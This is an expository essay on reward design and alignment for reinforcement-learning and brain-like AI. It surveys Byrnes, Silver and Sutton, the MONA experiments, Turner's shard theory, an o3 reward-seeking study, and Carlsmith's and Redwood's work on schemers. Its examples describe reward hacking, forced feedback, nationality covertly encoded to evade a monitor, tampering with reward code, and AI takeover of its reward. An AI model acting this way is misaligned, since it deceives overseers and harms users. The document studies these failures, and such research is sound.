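| What the assistant brings about | Recorded steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks, short nights | 12 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Moderate walks, full nights | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker, full nights | 40 | 8 | 48 | 64 |

The paint shaker beats moderate walks whenever steps have any positive weight. If the weight on steps is zero, only recorded sleep matters, and the assistant has a reason to drug the user. Byrnes imagines 100 signals instead of two and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If all of those rewards are dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

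The snake pit argument may be unfair to the plan. Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the details, and a neural network can do more than put weights on signals. It could learn to give no reward when the tracker is off the user's wrist, so the argument doesn't prove that every reward the network could express is bad. But the network would have to learn about the wrist from users' feedback, so the plan is only as reliable as that feedback.

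Silver and Sutton note that users' feedback could serve as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then earn more by forcing people to give good feedback. Penalizing the agent for signs of distress has the same weakness, because it can avoid the penalty either by upsetting people less or by stopping them from showing that they are upset. Byrnes makes the same argument against behaviorist rewards in general. Silver is probably right that a capable agent would notice distress, but it could then respond in either way.

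The comparison with goals that people set for each other also leaves out why those goals can be changed. A manager can change a salesman's targets because the salesman can't stop it and usually doesn't want to ruin the company. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on something similar being true of an agent that may be more capable than its users. They sketch the plan but report no experiments, so it remains open whether feedback would make an agent safe before the agent could interfere with the feedback.

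One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that companies might have to solve reward hacking anyway to get extreme capabilities, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is not much use. The reader thought the same tools could then help with alignment. Byrnes expects companies to fix the cheating they can see. But he worries that they would treat an agent's failed attempts to hide dangerous behaviour the same way, training until the attempts stopped appearing and then concluding that they had solved the problem.

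### The new companies and Sutton's view of succession

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the $1.1 billion the company raised in April, at a valuation of $5 billion, was Europe's largest seed investment. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

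Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company's "superlearner" will have no pretraining. They work for Sequoia, an investor in the company, and are describing a plan. If the plan succeeds and the AI is not ruthless, that will be close to the result that Byrnes said would definitely confuse him.

Sutton cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. A learned reward function is also an approximation, so the hypothesis supports Sutton's wish to keep adjusting the reward, but it also implies that the reward will always be wrong somewhere.

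Sutton is less worried than Byrnes about what happens if AIs end up in charge. He has said publicly that people should prepare for *AI succession*, in which AIs eventually take over from humans as the most capable beings, and should not fear it. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton points out that these AIs don't exist yet and asks whether the threat is a property of the AIs or something people project onto them because the AIs are unfamiliar. He denies that he is arguing for human extinction.

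Byrnes accepts the denial and calls Sutton mistaken rather than murderous. He suspects Sutton thinks people must either build superintelligence as fast as possible, even at the risk of extinction, or prevent it forever with a worldwide dictatorship. Someone who believed this could think extinction would be bad and still prefer the first option. Byrnes thinks people could instead build AIs that care about them. He points out that working adults could band together to rob their pets and retired parents, but don't want to.

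Sutton's question is reasonable as a warning about prejudice, since people have often feared strangers who meant them no harm. Byrnes answers with the example of the Native Americans who helped European settlers and were later betrayed. He also notes that Sutton is willing to reason about the abilities of AIs that don't exist yet, and Byrnes sees no reason to treat their motives differently. This disagreement affects how bad Sutton would consider a failure of the two-level reward, and so perhaps how much evidence he would want before trying it, but it doesn't affect whether the reward would work.

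### Fixed objectives and guardrails

LeCun's design depends less on trial and error. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 position paper, describes an agent that uses its world model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest predicted cost. The designers build in part of the cost, which learning can't change. A trained critic predicts how much of this built-in cost will arise later. LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI" and would include guardrails among the objectives. For a robot holding a kitchen knife, a guardrail might be a very large cost for moving the blade near a person.

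A guardrail of this kind has an advantage over an ordinary reward because the planner applies it to the predicted result before the agent acts, while a reward corrects the critic only afterwards. The guardrail also stays in force however much the agent learns, whereas a language model's good behaviour is a learned tendency that a clever prompt may get around.

Guardrails are difficult to write. The distance between a blade and a person is fairly easy to define, but "don't deceive anyone" is not, and the planner will consider any plan that the written rule allows. In his reply to Silver and Sutton's chapter, Byrnes imagines designers who tell an AI to maximize paperclips, see the problem, and add a rule against human distress signals. The AI then looks for the best plan that produces no such signals, which may be just as bad, and the designers need another rule.

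Designers could try to tie a guardrail to the AI's own concept of a person instead of a sensor reading, so that the AI could not evade it by covering the sensor. But they would have to find that concept inside a learned world model and rely on it in situations nobody had tested, and Byrnes doubts that concepts such as "human flourishing" would stay reliable in them.

People can also constrain the AI from outside, for example by unplugging it if it misbehaves. Byrnes thinks it is unwise to depend on such constraints if the AI still wants what they prevent, because people would be competing with an opponent that keeps getting more capable.

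### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose making the agent short-sighted. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learner in state s picks the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected value of the next state

where the value of the next state includes all the reward the agent expects afterwards. A MONA agent instead maximizes

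r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets credit for its foresight only when the overseer can see why the action would be useful.

A short-sighted robot in the warehouse has a discount of zero. The value of the doorway never spreads back to the corridor, so the robot can't learn by itself to head for the doorway. An overseer who knows the building could give it 9 points for standing in the doorway and 10 for reaching the charger, which ends the trip. An ordinary learner with the old discount of 0.9, given these rewards, would stay in the doorway forever, because 9 points at every step are worth 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90. The short-sighted robot compares only the immediate rewards, 9 and 10, so it goes to the charger.

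Rewarding progress can therefore work with a short-sighted agent, though it goes wrong with a far-sighted one. The bicycle agent circled its goal because moving away let it earn points for coming closer again, and an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to move away.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that no single step would earn alone. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its present state, reward and approval, while an ordinary learner also has an incentive to influence all the later ones. The MONA agent still gains by fooling its overseer about the present step, but not by preparing a deception that earns reward later.

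### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks, and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards as MONA.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of those tests it passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward,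 but its code did better on unseen, high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In five runs of each method, the penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the ordinary learner scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and when the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply while MONA's hardly changed.

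The ordinary learner had covertly encoded each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. Her summary was favorable about her finances when she was listed as Welsh, which in this data meant the loan should be accepted. It became a warning that she had very little left to spend when the researchers changed her nationality to English.

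A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this affected which strategies it tried.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera saw the first box go in. If the agent blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both and earn 2 points, which was worthwhile if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had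 to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent succeeded without cheating for at least one planning distance.

These results show that the method can work, but the grid experiment made the overseer's job easy. The researchers calculated the approval from a strategy that already behaved as they wanted, and nobody will have such a strategy for a task like founding a company. The two language-model experiments are also limited evidence about brain-like AGI, because it would start without pretrained habits.

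In a further loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which read each summary and made a loan decision. Approval depended on how that decision turned out. The cheating returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. Silver and Sutton recommend the opposite, with grounded rewards based on measured consequences, so that an agent can go beyond what its overseers understand.

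### What short-sighted agents give up

When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no overseer would have approved it. In Go, this limitation is purely a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or could exploit the error.

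Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that real AGI probably needs long-term goals. He points out that Silver and Sutton want to encourage effective strategies that humans can't understand, while the MONA group, Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, describe such strategies in strikingly similar terms but want to prevent them. Byrnes thinks both are describing the same ability, which makes an agent more useful and more dangerous.

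This objection concerns MONA's usefulness more than its safety. MONA agents can carry out long plans if the overseer sees where each step leads, and judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could consult research teams or prediction markets before approving a step. They also describe a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on approval beyond that. In the grid, planning further ahead tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. A company that wanted an AI to run a business for years would have to decide how much planning ability to give up, and its competitors might give up none.

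The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and fix those systems' cheating. They expected it to become necessary, but not sufficient, if agents could copy themselves or hide what they were doing. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Designers would have to keep each step small enough that it could not do unacceptable damage, and for a very capable agent the steps might have to be very small.

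MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers have given a model a lasting character in some other way, it may pursue a long deception that its training never rewarded.

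## The view that an agent trained on reward need not pursue reward

People who try to fix a reward function assume that the reward largely determines what an agent will want. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questioned this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). At the time, many people expected any very capable reinforcement learner to seek high reward for its own sake. Some thought this was true by definition, because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward. Turner replied that this definition describes how the agent is trained, not what it ends up wanting.

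### How reward changes an agent

Turner treats a reward as an event that strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and he suggests calling it a "cognition-updater". A cleaning robot that gets reward for picking up trash becomes more likely to have the thoughts that led it to the trash. This update doesn't require the robot to think about reward. The warehouse robot's critic works the same way. When the 10 points arrived, the critic raised its estimate for the doorway, so the robot came to value the doorway, not the points.

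Suppose an agent has learned to eat pizza because pizza brought reward, and it can now have either the reward without the pizza or the pizza without the reward. Turner calls the agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably takes the reward.

In 2022 he also argued that for reward to become an agent's main goal, the agent would probably have to start seeking it early in training, when it doesn't yet know that reward exists. People similarly come to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

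Turner and Quintin Pope built these ideas into *shard theory*. A shard is a learned habit of wanting that is active only in some situations. The warehouse robot might have one shard that pulls it towards chargers when its battery is low and another that pulls it away from moving forklifts. If a forklift is blocking the only charger, the robot's behaviour depends on which pull is stronger. On this account, an agent's values are the whole collection of its shards, and the agent isn't trying to maximize any single quantity. The collection can also resist change, as when someone avoids heroin because they care about their family.

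### Pope's case that good values may be easy to produce

Pope thinks human values form through a fairly simple learning process with ordinary rewards. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent and wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky often cites people's love of ice cream as a warning that training for one thing can produce another, since ice cream didn't exist when evolution shaped human taste.

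Pope answers that nothing went wrong within the life of the person who likes ice cream. They ate some, innate circuits that respond to sugar and fat triggered a reward, and they became more inclined to eat it again. Anyone who knew which actions brought reward could have predicted this. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward bad actions, but adds that this isn't easy, because modern systems often learn from reward functions that their developers don't know exactly.

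A commenter asked whether Pope was simply telling people to use the true reward function. Pope said he was only denying that ice cream shows a failure of reinforcement learning, not proposing anything. Another commenter pointed out that an agent eventually leaves its curated training data and has new experiences in the real world, where nobody chooses what gets rewarded. This objection is serious for brain-like AGI, which would keep learning on the job. A third reader suggested that the agent shouldn't learn in the field at all. It would log unexpected events, and developers would use the logs to improve a simulator and retrain the agent there. That would restore some control, but the agent would lose the continual learning that Byrnes thinks AGI needs.

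Pope also finds the similarity between brains and current AI reassuring. He says both combine a world model trained mostly by prediction with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. He infers that few kinds of learning process can produce a powerful mind, so future AIs will resemble people more than one would expect if they were drawn from a vast space of possible minds. Yudkowsky's example of a hard task is getting an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without doing anything destructive. Pope replies that nobody could raise a human to care only about that, either. He expects it to be much easier to give an AI goals that people have often pursued, because there are more examples to train on.

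That last argument depends on imitation, which brain-like AGI would lack. The rest is closer to Byrnes's own view than it seems, except that he counts social instincts among the innate rewards. If he is right, the decency of ordinary people is evidence only about the human reward function. But if Pope is right that decency comes mostly from ordinary rewards and ordinary learning, designers may not need to copy that function exactly. Seeing how a child develops with every innate human reward except the social ones would settle the disagreement, and sociopaths are the closest real cases.

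### Learners that plan

Turner's 2022 essay analysed *model-free* learners, which repeat whatever brought reward without predicting the results of their actions. Brain-like AGI would be *model-based*, meaning that it would predict those results. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, several contributors argue that this difference undermines his conclusion. Turner has said that he analysed only the model-free case but that the lesson is more general.

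The pseudonymous writer gwern gives an example with two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If someone then swaps the levers and stops the training, the network keeps choosing left forever, so it was not pursuing reward.

A network behaves differently if it has a memory, receives its recent rewards as input, and was trained on levers that swapped often enough. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then abruptly changes to the other, even though its weights are frozen. Suppose the good lever gives a reward half the time, the bad one never does, and there is a 1 in 32 chance that the levers have just swapped. Each failure is twice as likely if they have. After five failures the odds of a swap are 32 to 31, so it becomes worth trying the other lever. Both cases use the same model-free training algorithm,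 but here it produces a network that infers where the reward is.

This refutes any claim that model-free training can't produce a reward-seeker. It's less clear what the second network pursues. In a world with two levers, pursuing reward and pursuing the lever that gives reward are equivalent, and Turner's pizza test can't distinguish them.

Contributors also disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. One says it optimizes reward because it searches for moves with the highest estimated chance of winning. Turner accepts that a search would optimize reward if it computed the real reward of every outcome, but he denies that AlphaZero does so, because its search relies so heavily on learned estimates.

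Like AlphaZero, a brain-like planner would rely on its critic's learned estimates. If the critic has attached value to yellow signs, the planner will use all its foresight to find yellow signs. Turner is therefore right that such an agent need not want reward. But planning makes whatever it does want more dangerous, and, as Byrnes argues, an agent that keeps learning will tend to correct values that don't lead to reward.

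People are an obvious test of this view because they plan. Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and human decision-making, thinks people do optimize for reward, but badly. He notes that people die for causes and mostly say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfect pleasure, which fits Turner's view. But he thinks people refuse because they can vividly imagine the family they would leave behind and can't picture the pleasure they would gain. He expects more capable planners to add up future reward more accurately, and so to pursue it more strictly. Another contributor doubted this because some very rational people choose something they care about over reward. Herd admits that he knows of no experiment that directly addresses the question.

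### What an agent could want instead

Byrnes agrees that learned values can differ from reward, but he denies that this makes them good. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about reward-seeking, illustrates why with the fitness assistant from Silver and Sutton's proposal. The assistant might seize its own reward signal and defend it against everyone, force the user to exercise, as Byrnes feared, or suggest helpful routines. Turner's argument addresses only the first outcome. Even if he is right that brain-like AGI never cares about reward itself, his argument gives no reason to expect helpful routines rather than forced exercise.

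Turner says much the same in his follow-up, *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models often cheat on tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, and readers kept asking him whether this refuted his essay. He answers that the essay was about wanting the reward signal, and that this kind of cheating is specification gaming.

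A commenter on the same post found the distinction between the two less natural than Turner does, and suggested drawing the chain of causes that leads to reward and asking which step the AI values. For the warehouse robot, the chain runs from standing at the charger, to current flowing into the battery, to the code returning 10. A robot that values standing at the charger behaves as its designers hoped. One that values the current may take it from another robot's battery, and one that values the 10 may edit the code. All three get the same reward as long as chargers are the only source of current and the robot can't edit the code.

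### Turner's revised forecast

Turner still holds that reward is not by definition what an agent pursues. But he has dropped his argument about timing, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also worries that models have absorbed the stereotype of the clever AI that always pursues reward, and that they may act it out. For these reasons, he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

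The argument he withdrew for language models would apply to brain-like AGI, at least early on, because a learner with random initial weights would know nothing about reward. It would stop applying once the AGI had read about its own design, and the AGI's values could still change at that point because it keeps learning.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer. He would concede if a published result showed a system that chose reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings, and that tried to influence the reward signal itself. The system must not have been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. He makes a separate prediction, which matters more for brain-like AGI, about whether this would happen without the influence of stereotypes about AI, for instance in a model that had never read about AI.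 As evidence so far, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

More recent evidence fits his view less well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which taught one copy that the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

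| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also followed the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

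This doesn't meet Turner's conditions, because the model didn't tamper with anything and the grader it obeyed was rewarding completed tasks. Still, it shows reinforcement learning leading a model to prioritize whoever scores it over the people it works for. Højmark and colleagues didn't try to distinguish models that pursue a good score for its own sake from models that pursue it for some further purpose.

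### A toy model of reward-seeking

Why would training push a model in this direction? *Physics of RL* tries to answer with a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that. In other attempts it relies on "local" skill, meaning habits that work in one training environment and may not carry over to the next. The expected reward in an environment is

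expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. Training makes reward-seeking more common whenever s is greater than l. It also improves each skill in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both skills can eventually reach a perfect score. What the model learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

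A simplified version shows how these forces compete. Suppose there are N identical environments, reward-seeking carries over fully between them, and local skill doesn't carry over at all. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, the push on the log-odds of each quantity (the log-odds of p being log(p/(1 − p))) is

push on reward-seeking = N × p(1 − p)(s − l)

push on local skill = (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

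With made-up starting values of p = 1 percent, s = 0.9 and l = 0.5, and only one environment, the push on reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004, and the push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.25. Local skill improves so much faster that it catches up before reward-seeking can spread, leaving reward-seeking with no advantage. With 100 environments, the push on reward-seeking is about 0.4, which is initially larger than the push on local skill.

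If s stays at 0.9, solving the two equations gives the exact number of environments at which reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts before local skill catches up.

| Reward-seeking attempts at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 58 |
| 0.1% | about 570 |
| 0.01% | about 5,700 |

A model that almost never thinks about its grader can therefore come to do so habitually if its training is varied enough. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of pattern when reward-seeking skill also improves. On logarithmic axes, the boundary is nearly a straight line. It also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 different environments, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as local skill.

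The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task honestly doesn't help a model that is thinking about its grader. Readers pointed out that the theoretical model also omits the effort of reasoning about a grader. They added that skills such as arithmetic carry over between tasks, so varied training might reward honest general skills as much as it rewards reasoning about the grader. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from Geodesic, a research group that studies models just before reinforcement learning, adds that the result can depend on which strategies a model tries first. The o3 results fit the theory, but they come from a single training run and don't test whether variety was the cause.

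In these equations, if p is exactly zero, there is no push toward reward-seeking, however many environments there are. A brain-like AGI with no concept of reward would start with p at zero. But because it can plan, it wouldn't have to stumble on reward-seeking by chance. Once it had the concept, it could consider a plan for getting reward and have its critic rate the plan. By then it would have years of varied experience in which reward was one of the few things every success had in common. People are in roughly this position, though, and few who learn about dopamine make it their main goal in life.

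### Wanting reward and playing along for other reasons

An AI that pays close attention to its grader may want the reward itself, or it may want the reward as a means to something else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction in a 2023 report, which calls an AI a *training-gamer* if it understands how its developers train it and uses that understanding to seek reward. Some training-gamers value the reward itself. Carlsmith's "schemers", a narrower group than Byrnes's, seek it because doing well in training will give them or other AIs power later. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin was not a training-gamer, because it had learned the wrong goal without knowing that it was being trained.

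Carlsmith estimated that if the standard methods of the time produced a goal-directed AI somewhat above human level that understood its situation, there was about a 25 percent chance it would be a schemer. His main concern is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to perform well in training, so training could produce a schemer by giving it any of a great many goals. However, a schemer has to keep working out why performing well serves its goal, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. Before the AI understands its situation, training would also penalize it each time it gave up reward for the sake of something later.

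Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an AI safety organisation, widens the category of AIs that want reward. A *fitness-seeker* wants its behaviour to be selected by training, or wants something that leads closely to selection. One kind wants high reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its present action, which is the reward that follows it:

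G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A third kind, the *influence-seeker*, wants to be the system that developers end up using, even if that means giving up reward now.

These kinds of AI would respond differently to what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training in a sealed environment. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker and a schemer would both decline, so the test wouldn't distinguish between them. The test also fails if the AI doesn't believe the offer. If developers trained away every AI that failed, they might be left with the ones that know how to pass, and competition might leave them little time to start again.

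An AI that cares only about its present action might be safer, because seizing power in a single action is nearly impossible. MONA, which rewards one step at a time, could help produce such an AI. Redwood Research suggests that developers could then remove the overseer's approval for real tasks and give every step the same final reward. The AI would do long tasks as well as an ordinary reward-seeker while still caring only about one action at a time. Redwood Research doesn't rely on this, because the AI might cooperate across actions if, after gaining control at any one of them, it could easily reward the others.

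The danger from a brain-like agent that seeks reward depends largely on how long an episode lasts. An AI that gets its score after ten minutes of coding has little time to take over anything. Brain-like AGI would keep receiving reward for as long as it ran, and its critic would estimate reward far into the future, so its whole working life might count as one episode. Its best plan could then be to take control of the reward and of anyone who might interfere with it, even if it wanted no other power. For such an agent, Carlsmith's distinction matters more for what developers could detect than for how much harm the agent would do.

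The distinction may not last, either. Redwood Research thinks that an AI which mostly wants immediate reward, but has a slight interest in the distant future, could come to care more about the distant future as it reflects on its goals. An agent made of many shards would have the same imbalance, because its shards for the distant future, unlike those for the next ten minutes, give it a reason to shape what it becomes.

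## The view that methods built for language models will carry over

Redwood Research designed its tests for reward-seeking with language models in mind, and most alignment researchers now work on such models. Whether their methods would also work on brain-like AGI depends on how similar the two kinds of AI are. Byrnes complains in *Foom & Doom 2* that many colleagues see little difference between them because both are machine learning. He thinks the brain is a form of machine learning too, so he doesn't think the shared label shows that the two are alike. One colleague he quotes, RLHF co-inventor Paul Christiano, wrote in 2023 that in more than ten years there had been essentially no change in the basic paradigm that mattered for alignment.

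### The case for continuity

Byrnes also named Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who replied in the comments that Byrnes hadn't described his view accurately. Greenblatt accepts that aligning MuZero can be very different from aligning a language model, but he expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to work on AGI built either way. His examples are RLHF, interpretability (using a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing) and control (preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to).

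He also doubts that developers would build such an AGI separately from language models. If they return to systems like MuZero, he thinks a language model will probably be one component. How much this would help depends on the language model's role. In the warehouse robot, a language model used as the planner might mostly propose the sorts of things decent people do. If it served only as the world model, it would supply facts about people, but the critic would still determine how the robot used them.

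Greenblatt expects developers to build weaker versions of a MuZero-type AGI before they build a full one, so he doesn't foresee a sudden leap in abilities. He points out that benchmark scores showed no huge break in their trend when the field moved from pure reinforcement-learning agents to language models. This precedent supports his claim about speed better than his claim about methods, because the things that go wrong can change a great deal even while scores rise smoothly. During the same move, many researchers stopped worrying about specification gaming, a staple of alignment discussions in the 2010s.

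Another reader of the post hopes researchers can practice on weaker systems. Developers are already adding reinforcement learning to language models and may later add long-term memory and continual learning. Each addition brings back some of the dangers Byrnes describes, but the intermediate systems would lack some of the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous, so researchers could develop alignment methods on them in relative safety. The reader admits that adding the last missing ability would still be frightening, because methods that had worked until then might fail and nobody would get a second attempt.

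Byrnes says he is held back by the lack of an idea for the reward function, not by the lack of a scheming, slightly subhuman AI to experiment on. That may be true of his own work, but other people could still use such an AI to find out which of their ideas fail.

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he gives a more specific answer about interpretability. If researchers could reliably detect scheming, he is sure they would find it, because he thinks it is the natural result of how developers will train superintelligence. They could then delete the AI and train another, which would scheme too, or penalise the thoughts they detected, which would train the AI to hide them. This is a good reason to think interpretability wouldn't be enough, but a weaker reason to think it wouldn't carry over, because developers could at least use a working detector to learn which training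 methods had failed and which AIs not to release.

### Models that understand what people mean

Matthew Barnett concludes from the behavior of language models that *value identification*, the problem of getting a usable account of human values into an AI, is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. Those researchers used to illustrate the difficulty of giving an AI a goal with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the room. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Foom & Doom 2*, Barnett writes that GPT-4 reliably follows basic instructions, can tell moral from immoral actions fairly well, and generally does what he intends rather than what he literally asks. He doesn't claim that anyone has completely solved value identification.

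Byrnes thinks this doesn't help an AI whose desires come from a reward function written in code. Several readers suggested giving the reward function common sense by having a language model read a plain description of good conduct, judge what the AGI does, and reward it accordingly.

Byrnes replies that all his objections to a trained classifier also apply to this judge, including that it would punish only the lies it caught. One commenter added that words leave room for interpretation, and that a strong optimizer would choose whichever interpretation was most convenient for it. The reader who proposed the judge accepted that it would fail once the agent could find loopholes the judge couldn't see, but noted that the human brainstem trains a cortex far more intelligent than itself. In Byrnes's theory, though, the brainstem receives forecasts based on the cortex's activity, which a judge of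 outward behaviour would not have.

Another reader was more hopeful, arguing that judging is often easier than doing and that developers can make the judge as capable as the agent. The reader's example was spam filters, which are hard to get past. Byrnes answers that engineers improved spam filters by fixing failures they could see. He also argues that an agent is capable because it plans, has ideas and keeps learning. An equally capable judge would have to do the same in pursuit of a good goal, so it would already be an aligned AGI, which nobody knows how to build.

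Barnett's evidence therefore makes it much more plausible that designers could tell an AGI what they want. It doesn't show how to make a reinforcement learner want the same things, except perhaps while the learner is less capable than whatever evaluates it.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Some people hope that developers will avoid the problem by staying with language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that this wouldn't work. He thinks that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence. If someone does take them far beyond human writing, he thinks it will be by making them rely on reinforcement and planning, which will remove what made them safe. He expects the first outcome but says it hardly matters, since both end with a ruthless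 superintelligence.

He adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models that became AGIs would probably invent the more dangerous, brain-like kind themselves. They would refrain only if they were consistently wiser and better at coordinating than people, which he doesn't particularly expect.

The imaginary optimist in Byrnes's dialogue objects that people don't get far beyond their training either, since even a leading expert usually goes only one small step past what others have done. Byrnes agrees about individuals but replies that people together, with much the same brains as their ancestors in Ice Age Africa, have built an economy worth $100 trillion a year.

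A commenter questioned the second half of the dilemma, suggesting that reinforcement learning might turn a language model into a planner that still had roughly human goals, because the model started out imitating people. Byrnes's conclusion follows only if the human part of those goals would almost disappear, and he uses a thought experiment to argue that it would.

### The sealed box

In the sealed-box thought experiment, millions of language models would have to match humanity's progress since 30,000 BC without outside help.

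The models would need somewhere to keep their discoveries. This could be the *context window*, the text a model can consult as it works, which would have to hold textbooks for whole new sciences. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes a test of this idea, which nobody has run. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the subject consists of concepts that make sense only in terms of each other, such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors. A student needs weeks to absorb these concepts, and her brain changes as she learns, whereas the model's weights stay the same, so it reads the books "with fresh eyes" for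 every word fragment it writes.

The other possibility is to update the weights, but then the models need some way to choose what to train on. Byrnes thinks that if they trained on whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. As an invented example, suppose each new idea has a 99 percent chance of being correct, depends on the one before, and never gets checked. A chain of 100 ideas would then have a 37 percent chance of being free of error, and a chain of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

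The models would therefore have to select the ideas that worked, and Byrnes argues that centuries of selecting for any objective would make the models pursue it ruthlessly. Meanwhile, the influence of pretraining would fade as new material accumulated.

### Whether a good imitator would also discover things

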